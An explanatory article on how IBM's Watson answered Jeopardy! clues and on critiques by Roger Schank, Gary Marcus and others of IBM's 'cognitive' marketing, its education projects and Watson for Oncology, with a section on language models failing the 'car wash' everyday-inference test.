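# AI Researchers' Critiques of IBM Watson: Schank, Marcus, Etzioni and Others

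## How Watson answered questions, and what IBM said it could do

IBM Watson is a computer system that IBM built to answer questions in ordinary English on the American television quiz show Jeopardy! In a match broadcast in February 2011, it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably the show's two best players. IBM then gave the name Watson to a growing range of commercial products, which it described as "cognitive" systems that understand, reason and learn. Several AI researchers rejected that description. Roger Schank, a pioneer of AI research on language and memory, objected that Watson counted words and did not think. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that success at a quiz did not carry over to medicine, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni complained that IBM offered too little data to support its claims.

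"Watson" refers both to the program that won the quiz and to the brand under which IBM later sold a set of products and services, many of which worked differently. A critic can be right about one and wrong about the other, so it helps to know first what the program did.

### What the quiz demanded

A Jeopardy! clue is a statement with something missing, and the first contestant to press the buzzer may supply it. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Before they press, good players therefore need to judge whether they are likely to know the answer, and they have about three seconds to do so.

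The IBM team aimed to attempt roughly 70 percent of the clues and get more than 80 percent of those right. IBM already had a respectable question-answering system, which returned a specific answer where a search engine returns a list of documents. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) reported in *Building Watson* that this system got only 13 percent of 500 sampled Jeopardy! clues right. During his run of 74 straight wins in 2004, Jennings answered 62 percent of the clues on average and got 92 percent of those right.

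The clues were too varied for Watson to rely on looking answers up in a database. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different types of thing that a clue could ask for, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample. Watson could take its answer straight from a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. For the rest, it had to work from text that people had written for other purposes. Ferrucci (2013), the project's leader, later recalled that the team had assumed from the start that no single algorithm would solve the problem. They wrote many competing algorithms and used a statistical procedure to decide how far to trust each. They named the architecture DeepQA.

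### From clue to answer

Before any game, the team loaded Watson with encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire articles, literary works and related passages gathered from the web. It had no internet connection during play.

Watson first parsed the clue and looked for the word that indicated the type of answer. In a chess clue that referred to "this maneuver", that word was "maneuver" (the answer was castling). Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that the program picked out this word "without any attempt to understand its semantics". Other components then had to work out what would count as a maneuver.

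Watson then ran several queries on each of several search engines and extracted a few hundred candidate answers from the results. The team tuned this stage for breadth, and for about 85 percent of questions the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. If the search never found the right answer, no later step could recover it.

A quick filter cut the list to about a hundred candidate answers. The program then searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the query, and more than 50 scoring components graded the passages it retrieved. One of the team's examples is a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974. A retrieved passage reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." One scorer counts the words that the clue and passage share, and another measures their longest matching stretch. Both rate Ford about as highly as Nixon, so counting words alone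 could not have settled the answer to a clue like this one. A third scorer compares grammatical structure, which distinguishes the person pardoned from the person who granted the pardon, and favours Nixon.

Finally, the program merged duplicate answers, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. To set the weights for combining scores, the team ran the system on old clues with known answers, and a learning procedure estimated how reliable each scorer had been for each kind of question. The program ranked the candidates and gave each a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that it was right. It buzzed if the top score was high enough, given the state of the game.

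All this took two hours per clue on one processor, but two to six seconds on 2,880 processor cores. By 2010, when the program attempted 70 percent of the clues, it got about 85 percent of those right.

### The cytoplasm clue

*Building Watson*, a set of slides by the project's leader, Ferrucci (2010), with the same title as the paper, follows a $600 clue part of the way through these steps. The clue says that in cell division, mitosis splits the nucleus and cytokinesis splits "this liquid cushioning the ...". The answer is cytoplasm.

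The type here is "liquid". The searches produce organelle, vacuole, cytoplasm, plasma, mitochondria and blood, among others. One scorer then estimates how well each candidate fits the type. Plasma gets 0.7, cytoplasm and vacuole get 0.2 each, and organelle gets 0.1. The program would have answered "plasma" and lost $600 if it had used only these scores.

A passage describing cytoplasm as "a fluid surrounding the nucleus" supports it as an answer, but to use the passage, the program needs some link between "fluid" and "liquid". The slides put a question mark against WordNet, a hand-built database of relations between words, and a "yes" against a link that the program had learned from large volumes of text. It had given "fluid is a liquid" a score of 0.6 and "liquid is a fluid" a score of 0.5. In physics, every liquid is a fluid, but gases are fluids too, so the program had rated the false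 statement above the true one. This did no harm in the quiz, because writers on cells use the two words loosely and answering the clue depended on matching that usage.

### Two games, three evenings

Accounts of the match disagree about its format, partly because some reporters called each evening a round. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, who built the program's betting and buzzing strategies, describe it in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) as a two-game match decided on total points. IBM hosted the recording in January 2011. According to Rashid's *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (2011), the first game aired over two evenings, February 14 and 15. The second aired on February 16. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

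Two games are a small sample, but Watson had also won 39 of the 55 practice games it played in the autumn of 2010 against people who had reached the semi-finals or finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

Watson's success depended on game strategy and the buzzer as well as skill at answering questions. Tesauro and colleagues estimated by simulation that the program would have won 50 percent of its games with simple rules of thumb for betting, buzzing and choosing clues, and 70 percent with the methods they developed. According to IEEE Spectrum, Watson received each clue as a text file and got an electronic signal when the buzzers went live. A mechanical finger then pressed the button. IBM maintained that this was fair. The producers had also agreed to leave out clues that depended on pictures or sound.

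### Toronto

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, in Final Jeopardy, the last clue, which every contestant must answer. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle. Jennings and Rutter both wrote Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway, but Watson answered "Toronto?????".

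Chicago was second on the program's list of answers. *Watson Takes Lead in Day 2 of 'Jeopardy!' Match* (Rashid and Heussner, 2011) gives the confidence score for Toronto as about 30 percent. Other accounts put it at 14 percent, with Chicago at 11 percent. Both scores for Toronto are low enough that the program would very probably not have answered an ordinary clue.

Ferrucci offered several reasons for the mistake. Like about one clue in eight, this one didn't name the type of answer wanted; it only said "its". Only the category indicated the type, and the program had learned in training to give categories little weight, because Jeopardy! answers often fit them only loosely. There are also towns called Toronto in the United States, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League, so some text linked the name to American places. Chris Welty, also on the team, suspected the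 grammar of the second half of the clue, where the word "airport" is implied.

A human contestant would rule out Toronto because the category was "U.S. Cities." DeepQA treated an answer's type as one piece of evidence among others, so a bad fit lowered a candidate's score without eliminating it. Its geography component, as Ferrucci and colleagues describe it, preferred Beijing to Sydney when a clue asked for an Asian city. But that component helped only after the program had determined that the clue asked for a city in a particular place, and Ferrucci said American cities would have received more weight if the clue itself had included the words "U.S. city." The program therefore most likely failed to work out what the clue asked for, rather than lacking a fact about Toronto.

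Watson also made mistakes on clues that were not vague. The New Atlantis (2011) listed the program's errors, and many of them are answers of the wrong kind. A clue about stolen paintings asked for "this art period", and Watson answered "Picasso". For a clue that defined eavesdropping, its first choice was "eavesdropper".

The program had bet only $947 on the Toronto clue. Contestants place their Final Jeopardy bets after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the small bet could not have resulted from low confidence in the answer, as Rashid suggested. The score is a better explanation, since Watson had $36,681 to Rutter's $5,400 and Jennings's $2,400, with a whole game still to play. The bet was sensible, but it is no evidence that the program detected its lack of knowledge about airports. The confidence score is better evidence of that.

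### The "Cognitive Era"

IBM presented Watson's quiz victory as part of a larger change in computing. In 2013 John E. Kelly III, the head of IBM Research, and the writer Steve Hamm used the phrase "era of cognitive computing" in the subtitle of their book *Smart Machines*. Kelly defined the term more fully in *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an article for the Computing Research Association written after IBM opened its Watson Health division in April 2015. He described cognitive computing as the use of systems able to "learn at scale, reason with purpose, and naturally interact" with people. He presented Watson as the first such system and wrote that since the quiz it had "developed understanding, reasoning, and learning that go far beyond deciphering information".

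In the same article, Kelly wrote that none of this involves "either sentience or autonomy" on the part of machines. He said their purpose was to add to human abilities, and that people would continue to supply the goals, common sense and ethical values. He proposed judging cognitive computing by practical measures such as return on investment, curing diseases and saving lives, rather than by how well it imitated people. These measures don't test "understanding" separately, but they do commit IBM to results that outsiders could check.

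Kelly's word "learning" fairly describes the program that played the quiz, which learned its weights and its link between fluids and liquids from data. By 2010 it could also adjust during a game to the answers already revealed in a category. But Kelly's contrast with systems that are "explicitly programmed" is too sharp, since the program also had 6,000 rules for parsing clues and finding answer types, according to Ferrucci's slides.

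"Reasoning" is harder to judge. Given a clue about a man who took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. This is a real inference, though a short one and of a kind the programmers had provided for. The journalist Stephen Baker, who spent a year with the team, therefore went slightly too far when he told Cook, in *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that Watson could easily find the freezing point of water but "could draw no conclusions from it".

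*Your cognitive future*, a report for executives from the IBM Institute for Business Value, made bolder claims than Kelly. It defined "reasoning" as how cognitive systems show insights "very similar to those of humans". It said that these systems begin to build models of themselves and the world, "much like the human brain", and that their decisions are "bias free". Baker, however, wrote that the engineering team had paid little attention to the brain and that any parallels were superficial. The report also printed a dictionary definition of "cognitive" that refers to "conscious mental activities", which is hard to reconcile with Kelly's denial of sentience. It did warn that unrealistic expectations could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest in the field.

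### Bob Dylan and "outthink"

Most people heard these claims through advertising. In October 2015, IBM launched a commercial in which Bob Dylan talks with Watson (Vanian, 2015, *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue*). In the script, as Adweek described it, Watson tells Dylan that it has read all his lyrics to improve its language skills and that it can read 800 million pages per second. It says his major themes are that "time passes and love fades", and Dylan replies, "That sounds about right." Watson adds that it has never known love, and Dylan suggests that they write a song together. He walks out when Watson starts to sing.

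Companion ads featured Jennings and an actress playing a cancer survivor. The campaign's slogan centered on the word "outthink", and The Creative Ham's *TBT* listed creativity, competitors and cancer among the things Watson would help companies outthink. Ann Rubin, an IBM vice president, told Adweek that this was "more than an advertising campaign" and that it expressed the company's point of view.

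There was some real analysis behind the joke about Dylan's themes. The campaign's entry for the Cannes Lions, an advertising award, says that IBM scientists fed the system more than 300 of his songs, and that cognitive systems have "human" characteristics and can therefore "understand, reason, and learn". A later entry, for the 2017 Effie awards, credits five years of this image-building with lifting IBM's new revenues by $900 million in a year. That figure comes from people with an interest in the campaign's success, but it does show that they thought the friendly character was meant to raise revenue.

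### What the name covered

The character in the commercials combined a quiz champion with products that did quite different jobs. The IBM Institute for Business Value described three of these products, and only the first looks much like Jeopardy!. At USAA, a financial company serving military families, a Watson product answered questions about leaving the armed forces, after a team spent more than six months training it, starting from 2,000 questions. WellPoint, a health insurer, used another to advise nurses on whether to approve treatment requests. At Baylor College of Medicine, a third went through 70,000 scientific articles to predict which proteins act on p53, a protein involved in many cancers.

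IBM had some grounds for thinking that the method would work on other kinds of questions. In 2010 the team tried DeepQA on questions from a long-running, government-backed evaluation of question answering. It got 51 percent right unchanged, and 67 percent after the team added components for the new task and retrained the weights. Those were still short factual questions with known answers. Ferrucci described a medical machine that would work differently from the quiz program. It would ask the doctor for more information and present the evidence for each of several possible diagnoses. In 2013 he was still writing about this machine in the future tense, though IBM was already selling Watson for cancer care.

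## Roger Schank: Watson counts words and does not think

Roger Schank (1946–2023) had been trying to get computers to understand language since the 1960s. DeepQA searched text for evidence, whereas Schank wanted to give a program the knowledge that people bring to a text, which writers usually leave out because their readers already have it. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away*, he taught at Stanford and Yale before moving to Northwestern in 1989. He also co-founded the journal *Cognitive Science* and founded the Cognitive Science Society.

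### Scripts, plans and cases

Schank held that words are only a way of getting at the concepts beneath them. DT Next's *In memoriam* recounts that he devised a set of symbols, which he called conceptual dependency, to represent those concepts. For example, one symbol covers both receiving a meal and handing money to a cashier, because both transfer something from one person to another.

In the 1975 paper *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank added knowledge of what normally happens. In one example, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The story doesn't introduce the waitress or the chef, and it never mentions John sitting down. Readers fill in these details from what Schank called a script, a stored chain of events for a familiar situation, with each event making the next one possible.

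Other stories have no script. In one, a man wants to become chief supervisor at his plant, so he goes to get some arsenic. Readers have no stored sequence for this, but they know that people want power and that some will do terrible things to get it. Schank argued that readers understand the story by finding the man's goal and a plan that connects it to what he does.

In the 1980s Schank developed case-based reasoning, in which a program compares a new situation with stored ones and updates its stored knowledge as a result. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) made this kind of learning his test of intelligence, which he said "means getting better over time". He accepted that, by this test, nobody had yet built any AI.

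In the 1991 paper, Schank admits how hard it was to make his own approach work on a useful scale. In 1976 his students built SAM, a program that used scripts to answer questions about stories. In one story, John gets a burnt hamburger and leaves the restaurant. The story doesn't mention the check, but SAM answered that John had not paid, because he was angry. The inference was impressive, but SAM was slow and could read only a few stories. Its successor, FRUMP, covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on about 75 percent of the stories within them. Schank then had to hire people to enter more knowledge by hand, and after a year FRUMP was only slightly more robust. His company ended up with a much narrower program, which read messages about international bank transfers and took about thirty person-years to get working.

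### "Watson is a fraud"

Schank applied his doubts about machine thinking to his own programs too. Schank (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denied that a computer able to play Jeopardy! showed that AI was on its way. He also wrote that the medical conversation program he was then building was not intelligent and did not know what it was saying.

A year later, in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), Schank discussed one of Watson's mistakes. The clue was about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. After a human contestant wrongly guessed a missing arm, Watson answered "What is a leg?" and was marked wrong, because the oddity was that the leg was missing. Schank thought the program could name body parts but did not understand why people would find a one-legged gymnast odd. His explanation is plausible, and it fits other answers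 in which Watson gave the wrong kind of thing, such as "Picasso" for an art period. But he was wrong to write that "Watson depends on Google", because the program played offline.

His best-known attack, *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, is a blog post of November 19, 2015, about the Bob Dylan commercial. Schank was angry that Watson summed up Dylan's themes as passing time and fading love. He wrote that people who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer. Yet "The Times They Are a-Changin'" mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights, so a program that counts its words can't connect it with either. A listener has to know what was happening when Dylan sang it to make that connection.

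This is a good argument against analyzing lyrics alone, but it is weaker against DeepQA. To show that Dylan was a protest singer, Schank quoted a website's list of his best protest songs, and DeepQA was built to find such passages. With that page in its collection, the program could have linked Dylan to the civil rights movement. Schank would have replied that it was only repeating a person's conclusion. He made nearly that point about the website when he said he knew a human had written it, because Watson could not draw real conclusions by counting words.

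His other example is harder to answer by finding the right passage. Suppose someone says they are worried about a friend who has been buying a lot of sleeping pills. Most people would think of suicide and suggest going to see the friend. As with the man who bought arsenic, the listener has to work out what somebody may be planning, but also has to see that the speaker may want help.

Schank then said that a reasoner must have goals, plans and ways of carrying them out, an understanding of what other people may believe, and past experiences to reason from. He added that a point of view helps, and asked what Watson thought about ISIS. These conditions are much stricter than IBM's, so part of their dispute is about what "reasoning" means. IBM's John Kelly had already said that people would supply the goals, so by Schank's definition he had conceded that Watson did not reason.

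Schank's post criticizes both Watson and the way IBM advertised it. He granted that Watson could "crunch words" and that this might be valuable to some people, but he wrote that IBM's statements about it upset him most. "Fraud" is too strong a word for the Dylan scene, which few viewers would have taken for a recording of a real conversation. The charge is stronger against IBM's claim, which it also made outside the script, that cognitive systems "understand, reason and learn".

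### The schoolteacher and Sesame Street

Schank went through another Watson commercial line by line in *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (January 17, 2016). In the ad, Watson greets a teacher of small children by name and says it has read that hers is the hardest job in the world. It offers her other educators' accumulated advice and a curriculum for each student based on aptitude, development and geography. When she asks how to keep the children quiet, Watson answers that there is no known solution.

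Schank asked how a program would choose that remark about the job from everything it had read about teachers, which presumably included the fact that teachers teach. To choose well, it would need some idea of what strangers say to each other and why. He also thought the remark was condescending, and that a good teacher would have asked the woman what her problem was. He allowed that Watson could probably give more math problems to a student who had got some wrong, but he thought designing a curriculum meant finding out what a student wanted to learn and what was hard about it.

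Some of this criticism is aimed at fiction, since a scriptwriter decided that Watson would recognize the teacher, and the last line is a joke about children. But any real conversational product would face the problem of choosing what to say, and IBM was trying to build such a product for schools at the time.

Schank's third post, *Could IBM stop lying about Watson already?* (April 28, 2016), responds to two items he had seen that day. The first was an article on whether companies would soon stop needing data scientists, since IBM believed Watson could do their work. Schank imagined a life insurer asking Watson for the worst policy it could write, and doubted that the program would know what "worst" meant there. However, the article described IBM as "replacing (or supplementing)" data scientists, a smaller claim than the one he attacked. He also had a stake, because his firm was teaching data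 analytics to an insurance company.

The second was IBM's partnership with Sesame Street to make learning tools for children. Schank expected a program that would find the words a child struggled with and provide practice, which good parents and teachers already do. He would rather have asked children what they wanted to learn, and he doubted that Watson could make sense of "I want to be a fireman."

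None of the three posts reports a trial of Watson. In April Schank searched Google for help with his insomnia, found nothing useful and concluded that Watson would do no better. He may have been right, but he based this prediction on his view of how Watson worked.

### The ten-question test

Schank made his standard more specific in September 2017, in FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*, by listing ten questions that he said any person could answer easily and no computer could answer well. He didn't claim that computers would never answer them well.

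In one of them, you invite a friend to dinner and he tells you that he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, will he use a knife and fork, and why won't he change his plans? He has not mentioned eating or cutlery, so to answer you need to know that people order food in order to eat it, that they don't like to waste it, and that they usually eat pizza with their hands. With that knowledge, you can also see that he is declining the invitation. You are using a script to understand him, much as in SAM's story about the burnt hamburger.

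In another, someone says he is thinking of driving from his home in Florida to New York next week, and asks what you think. Schank says the answer depends on who is asking. If his car is old, he may be wondering whether it will survive the trip. If it is new, he may want to know whether a long drive is a good way to break it in. He may be asking a friend in New York about icy roads, or hinting to a friend in Virginia that he needs a bed for the night. General knowledge is enough to list these possibilities, but you would have to know the man to tell which one he means. A human stranger would also have to ask him.

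The ten questions therefore test quite different things:

| What the question mainly needs | Schank's questions |
|---|---|
| Everyday inference | What will the friend who ordered pizza do? Can Watson help me make smarter decisions? Does this article make sense? |
| Curiosity | What would you ask Bob Dylan? What would you ask Stephen King about writing a novel? |
| A personal history | Do you love your parents, your spouse or your dog more? How can I grow my business? |
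| Acquaintance with the speaker | Should I drive to New York? What did I advise a boy who wants to leave school and learn car repair? Is there anything else I need to know? |

The sorting is rough. Schank thought that judging whether an article makes sense also requires comparing it with one's own beliefs. The question about car repair is easier than it looks, because he had argued publicly for years that children should follow their own interests, and a program could find the answer in his blog. He guessed that Watson could help people make smarter decisions, because it could analyze data and people decide better with more information. He denied only that Watson could make the decision itself, since that would require ranking goals and foreseeing consequences.

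### How language models handle such questions

The best-known recent test of everyday inference resembles the pizza question. A Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, as *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts. The right choice depends on the car having to be there, which people leave unsaid because it is obvious. One answer, which appears in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, explained that starting the car and finding a spot would take longer than the walk.

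In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich found that nearly every major model made this mistake, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company behind the test also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5 percent correctly chose to drive. People did better than most of the models, but Schank's "any person" overstates how well people do.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigates the cause by measuring how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" for trips to a nearby car wash, gas station and tire shop. Six of the models together answered only 9 of 108 prompts correctly. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the stated goal had small and inconsistent effects. The models' preference also varied with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible. They had learned that people walk short distances and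 barely took account of what the trip was for. Schank would have recognized this failure to use the speaker's goal. The experiment is limited because the models had to answer without reasoning first, though the seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, still got 16 of 18 prompts right.

The error also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials with a short structured prompt, so it could evidently work out that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts, it was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) suggests a wider pattern, in which models trained to reason were nearly perfect where everyday reasoning follows textbook logic and much weaker where it does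 not.

The closest evidence on questions that depend on knowing the speaker comes from tests that give a model a record of earlier conversations. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), versions of GPT-5 scored only 40 to 55 percent at inferring preferences a user had never stated. Models generally did worse when a user's tastes went against the stereotype, which suggests that they often defaulted to what most people like. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses 2,500 long sequences of real dialogue, found that a memory system helps models recall facts about a user but does not guarantee replies that suit that user better. A model with such a memory might recall that the man in Florida has an old car and still fail to infer that he is worried about it.

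These benchmarks don't measure curiosity or personal history. A language model can easily produce a question for Bob Dylan, but Schank wanted one that came from a wish to know the answer, and we can't tell that from the wording alone.

### Was Watson only counting words?

"Counting words" is an unfair description of DeepQA, because some of its scorers, such as the one for grammatical structure, did more than that. Watson arguably met even Schank's own 1991 standard, since it learned from old clues and could adjust during a game. His charge holds up better if "counting words" means working without any model of what people want. DeepQA didn't need such a model to win a quiz, but in the case of the sleeping pills, the problem is to work out what the friend wants.

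Schank's complaint about the word "cognitive" is also weaker than he thought. He founded a company called Cognitive Systems in 1981 and published *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984, and he accused IBM of liking his words without having read his work. But Cognitive Systems' program for bank transfers had no goals, beliefs or view on ISIS either. If the name was acceptable for that company, the objection to IBM has to be about how much IBM promised. Schank makes this point elsewhere in the post, where he says he never thought that his computers were going to "outthink people".

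IBM could also reply that Schank applied the wrong test, since Kelly's article for CRA had proposed practical results as the measure. Education is a fair area in which to judge Watson by its results, because IBM spent five years trying to make it a tutor.

### Watson as a tutor

*A Cautionary AI tale* (Toppo, 2024) tells the story through Satya Nitta, who led the work at IBM Research. Nitta persuaded the company to spend more than $100 million, and the team grew to 130 technologists on four continents. Sesame Workshop and the publisher Pearson joined as partners. One plan was for a talking Elmo doll that would assess children's skills in conversation, which is much more ambitious than the word practice Schank had expected.

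The team had students write answers in their own words so that they could have a conversation with the tutor. Some typed "IDK" ("I don't know"), and even those who took part wrote shorter and shorter answers. The tutor had "little to no discernible impact" on learning, and by 2017 the project had essentially ended.

Nitta's explanation is that the team overlooked engagement. He told Toppo that in a human conversation he watches the other person's view of the world develop, and he did not know how a "soulless bot" could do that. This is close to Schank's complaint that Watson had no model of the person it was talking to. But students' boredom is not direct evidence that Watson failed to understand them, since people also get bored with teachers who do understand them.

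Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on Pearson's side of the project, described a failure that bears more directly on Schank's charge. Her colleagues trained Watson on thousands of student answers to textbook questions. It seemed to work for the first few questions, but when a student asked something unexpected, it either could not answer or gave answers that made no sense. In more than a year on the project, she never saw a version she thought would succeed.

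DiCerbo later moved to Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons, and in 2022 got early access to the model behind ChatGPT. A student there asked the chatbot about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, which scholars read as a symbol of hopes out of reach. It replied with a question about whether she had hopes and dreams like that herself, and a long conversation followed. Schank said a good teacher would respond this way, but this response came from software that predicts the next word. This is only one anecdote, and DiCerbo herself doesn't regard Khan Academy's chatbot as a full-time tutor. Nitta wants several years of independent research before he will believe such tools make a large difference.

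### The AI winter that did not come

Schank ended his November 2015 post by predicting that "AI winter is coming soon." He expected IBM's claims to do the same damage as the exaggerated claims once made for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. By his own account in *Where's the AI?*, he had run a conference panel in 1982 on the AI winter likely to follow from those earlier claims, and he dated the winter that followed to 1984. Kelly had credited Watson's quiz victory with ending the last AI winter.

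The second forecast was wrong. IBM did retreat from Watson in health care, and *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) records that Schank reissued his post in February 2021 with a comment on a *Wall Street Journal* article about the retreat. But the disappointment was largely limited to Watson, and funding for AI research kept growing. Much of it went to language models, which learn from statistical patterns in text, the approach Schank had been urging the field to give up.

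## Gary Marcus: success at Jeopardy! did not carry over to medicine

Gary Marcus taught at New York University and sold a machine-learning company to Uber. Schank had argued mostly from how he thought Watson worked, but Marcus made his fullest case in 2023, when he could look back at how IBM's products had fared in hospitals. He admired the quiz program but criticized IBM for expecting the same technology to treat cancer.

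### From praise to criticism

Marcus spoke favorably of Watson in 2012, when he thought people expected too much of deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in data. In *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, Marcus (2012) pointed out that the most powerful AI systems, "like Watson", combined many techniques, from statistical inference to deductive reasoning.

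Marcus was less enthusiastic a year later. In *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, Marcus (2014) listed a *New York Times* article about Watson's new use in cooking among overexcited stories about AI.

Marcus was openly dismissive by 2019, when he and Davis wrote in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*, that almost 95 percent of Jeopardy! answers are titles of Wikipedia pages. They concluded that winning is often just a matter of finding the right article. That makes the quiz sound easier than it was, since Wikipedia has millions of pages and IBM's earlier question-answering system had failed on most of the clues. But the figure helps explain why the skill might not carry over to medicine. A Jeopardy! answer is usually the name of something, whereas a treatment plan has to take account of a patient's tumor, age, other illnesses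 and earlier drugs, so it won't be the title of an encyclopedia page.

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, think that understanding a story requires building a mental model of its people, objects and events, including what the text leaves out. In their example, from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, a boy, Almanzo, asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, and Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. To explain the slap, a reader has to infer that Mr. Thompson had assumed the pocketbook was there and is now checking. This view is close to Schank's. Marcus and Davis credit his scripts as an early attempt, but they think stories require many more kinds of knowledge than scripts contain.

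### The podcast

Marcus told Watson's story at length in the first two episodes of his podcast *Humans vs. Machines*, which began on April 25, 2023, according to Audacy's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Expert Gary Marcus to Host New Podcast* (2023). The first episode, *And the winner is…Watson!*, is full of praise, and in it Marcus called Ferrucci "probably one of the greatest technical managers in the history of AI". He also went through the clue about cytoplasm and said that Watson did not know what mitosis is, or even what "cushioning" means, and could only make educated guesses from text that used these words.

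In the second episode, *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, Marcus said that IBM's biggest mistake was to think that in AI one size fits all. Jeopardy! was mainly about memory, and a good memory does not make someone a good doctor, because doctors also have to reason about situations they have not seen before.

Even within Jeopardy!, the program's skill did not carry over completely from one period of the show to another. Ferrucci told Marcus that the team had been testing it on decades of old games without looking at the dates. When someone sorted the results by year, they found that performance was 10 percent lower for games after about the mid-1980s, because the show's writing had changed. The drop made the program uncompetitive against top players, and the team had to work hard to recover. DeepQA had, however, improved on another set of factual questions once the team adapted it. The method could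 evidently work on a new task if its builders had plenty of questions with known answers to train it on, but such answers were much harder to get in cancer care.

### Memorial Sloan Kettering and MD Anderson

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer center in New York, was one of IBM's first medical partners. Ari Caroline, who worked on the project there, told Marcus that he had expected joint research. He wanted to teach Watson to read doctors' notes, because hospitals build their electronic records around billing and much of what matters for treatment is only in the notes. With breast cancer, for example, the diagnosis code often gives the extent of the disease, but doctors recorded in free text whether the tumor was HER2-positive, which affects the choice of drugs.

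The research never happened. IBM sent corporate staff, who asked for data and doctors' time. When Caroline's team tried Watson on patient records, it was "frequently wrong", and it made recommendations even when it didn't have enough information. The quiz program's confidence score had let it avoid clues it would probably get wrong, but that feature apparently did not carry over to medicine either.

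Caroline had fallen out with IBM, which he accused of a "bait and switch". He left the project by 2014, around the time IBM began selling its cancer product, so his account covers only early versions. IBM did not respond when Marcus asked for comment.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had its own Watson project, meant to recommend treatments and match patients to clinical trials. Davenport and Ronanki write in *Artificial Intelligence for the Real World* that the center put it on hold in 2017, after costs had passed $62 million and before anyone had used it on patients. The spending is weaker evidence against the technology than it looks, because University of Texas auditors, according to an account quoted by Science-Based Medicine, found that Watson met its early goals and blamed officials who ignored the center's own IT experts and mishandled the funds.

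The project also had technical problems. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, which interviewed Lynda Chin, who led the project. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to process the acronyms, errors and shorthand in medical records. There were also too few patients. Chin said even 10,000 people with lung cancer is not a large number for finding the subsets who respond to a treatment in a certain way.

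### What STAT found

IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, grew out of the work at Memorial Sloan Kettering. STAT's reporters found that its treatment recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen doctors at that hospital. It searched the medical literature only for studies to display alongside a recommendation. The reporters watched doctors train it on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide, sometimes with little evidence, which treatments it should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended).

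This complicates Marcus's argument. The quiz program searched text for the best-supported answer, whereas doctors supplied the treatments for the medical product. That IBM needed doctors to do this fits his view that the quiz method did not suit the task. But it also means that some of the product's faults came from what a single hospital had taught it, and those faults are weak evidence about the quiz program.

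Tests of the product usually measured how often it agreed with local doctors, and the results varied widely. Science-Based Medicine gives 96 percent for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore, 83 percent across several cancers in Bangkok, and 43 percent for gastric cancer in Incheon, South Korea. In an unpublished Danish study that STAT described, the rate was about 33 percent, and the hospital decided not to buy the product. These numbers mostly measure how closely local practice resembles that of one New York hospital. IBM attributed the low Korean figure to different treatment guidelines.

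A high rate of agreement doesn't show that patients benefited, since the doctors had reached the same conclusion without help. The product had more to offer where there were no specialists. Doctors at a hospital without oncologists in Mongolia's capital followed the product's advice nearly every time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. STAT gave no figures for how their patients fared.

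In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* (2018), the slides largely attributed these recommendations to Watson's training, in which IBM's engineers and the hospital's doctors had used a small number of invented patients instead of real patient data.

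IBM disputed the report. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes its reply that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, that these had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that it had released 11 updates in a year. The updates may have fixed some of the problems, but the other figures measure only how widely the products were used. Morris also wrote that no patients were harmed, but Casey Ross, one of the STAT reporters, told Marcus more cautiously that they "never got any examples of patient harm". IBM had always intended a doctor to make the final decision.

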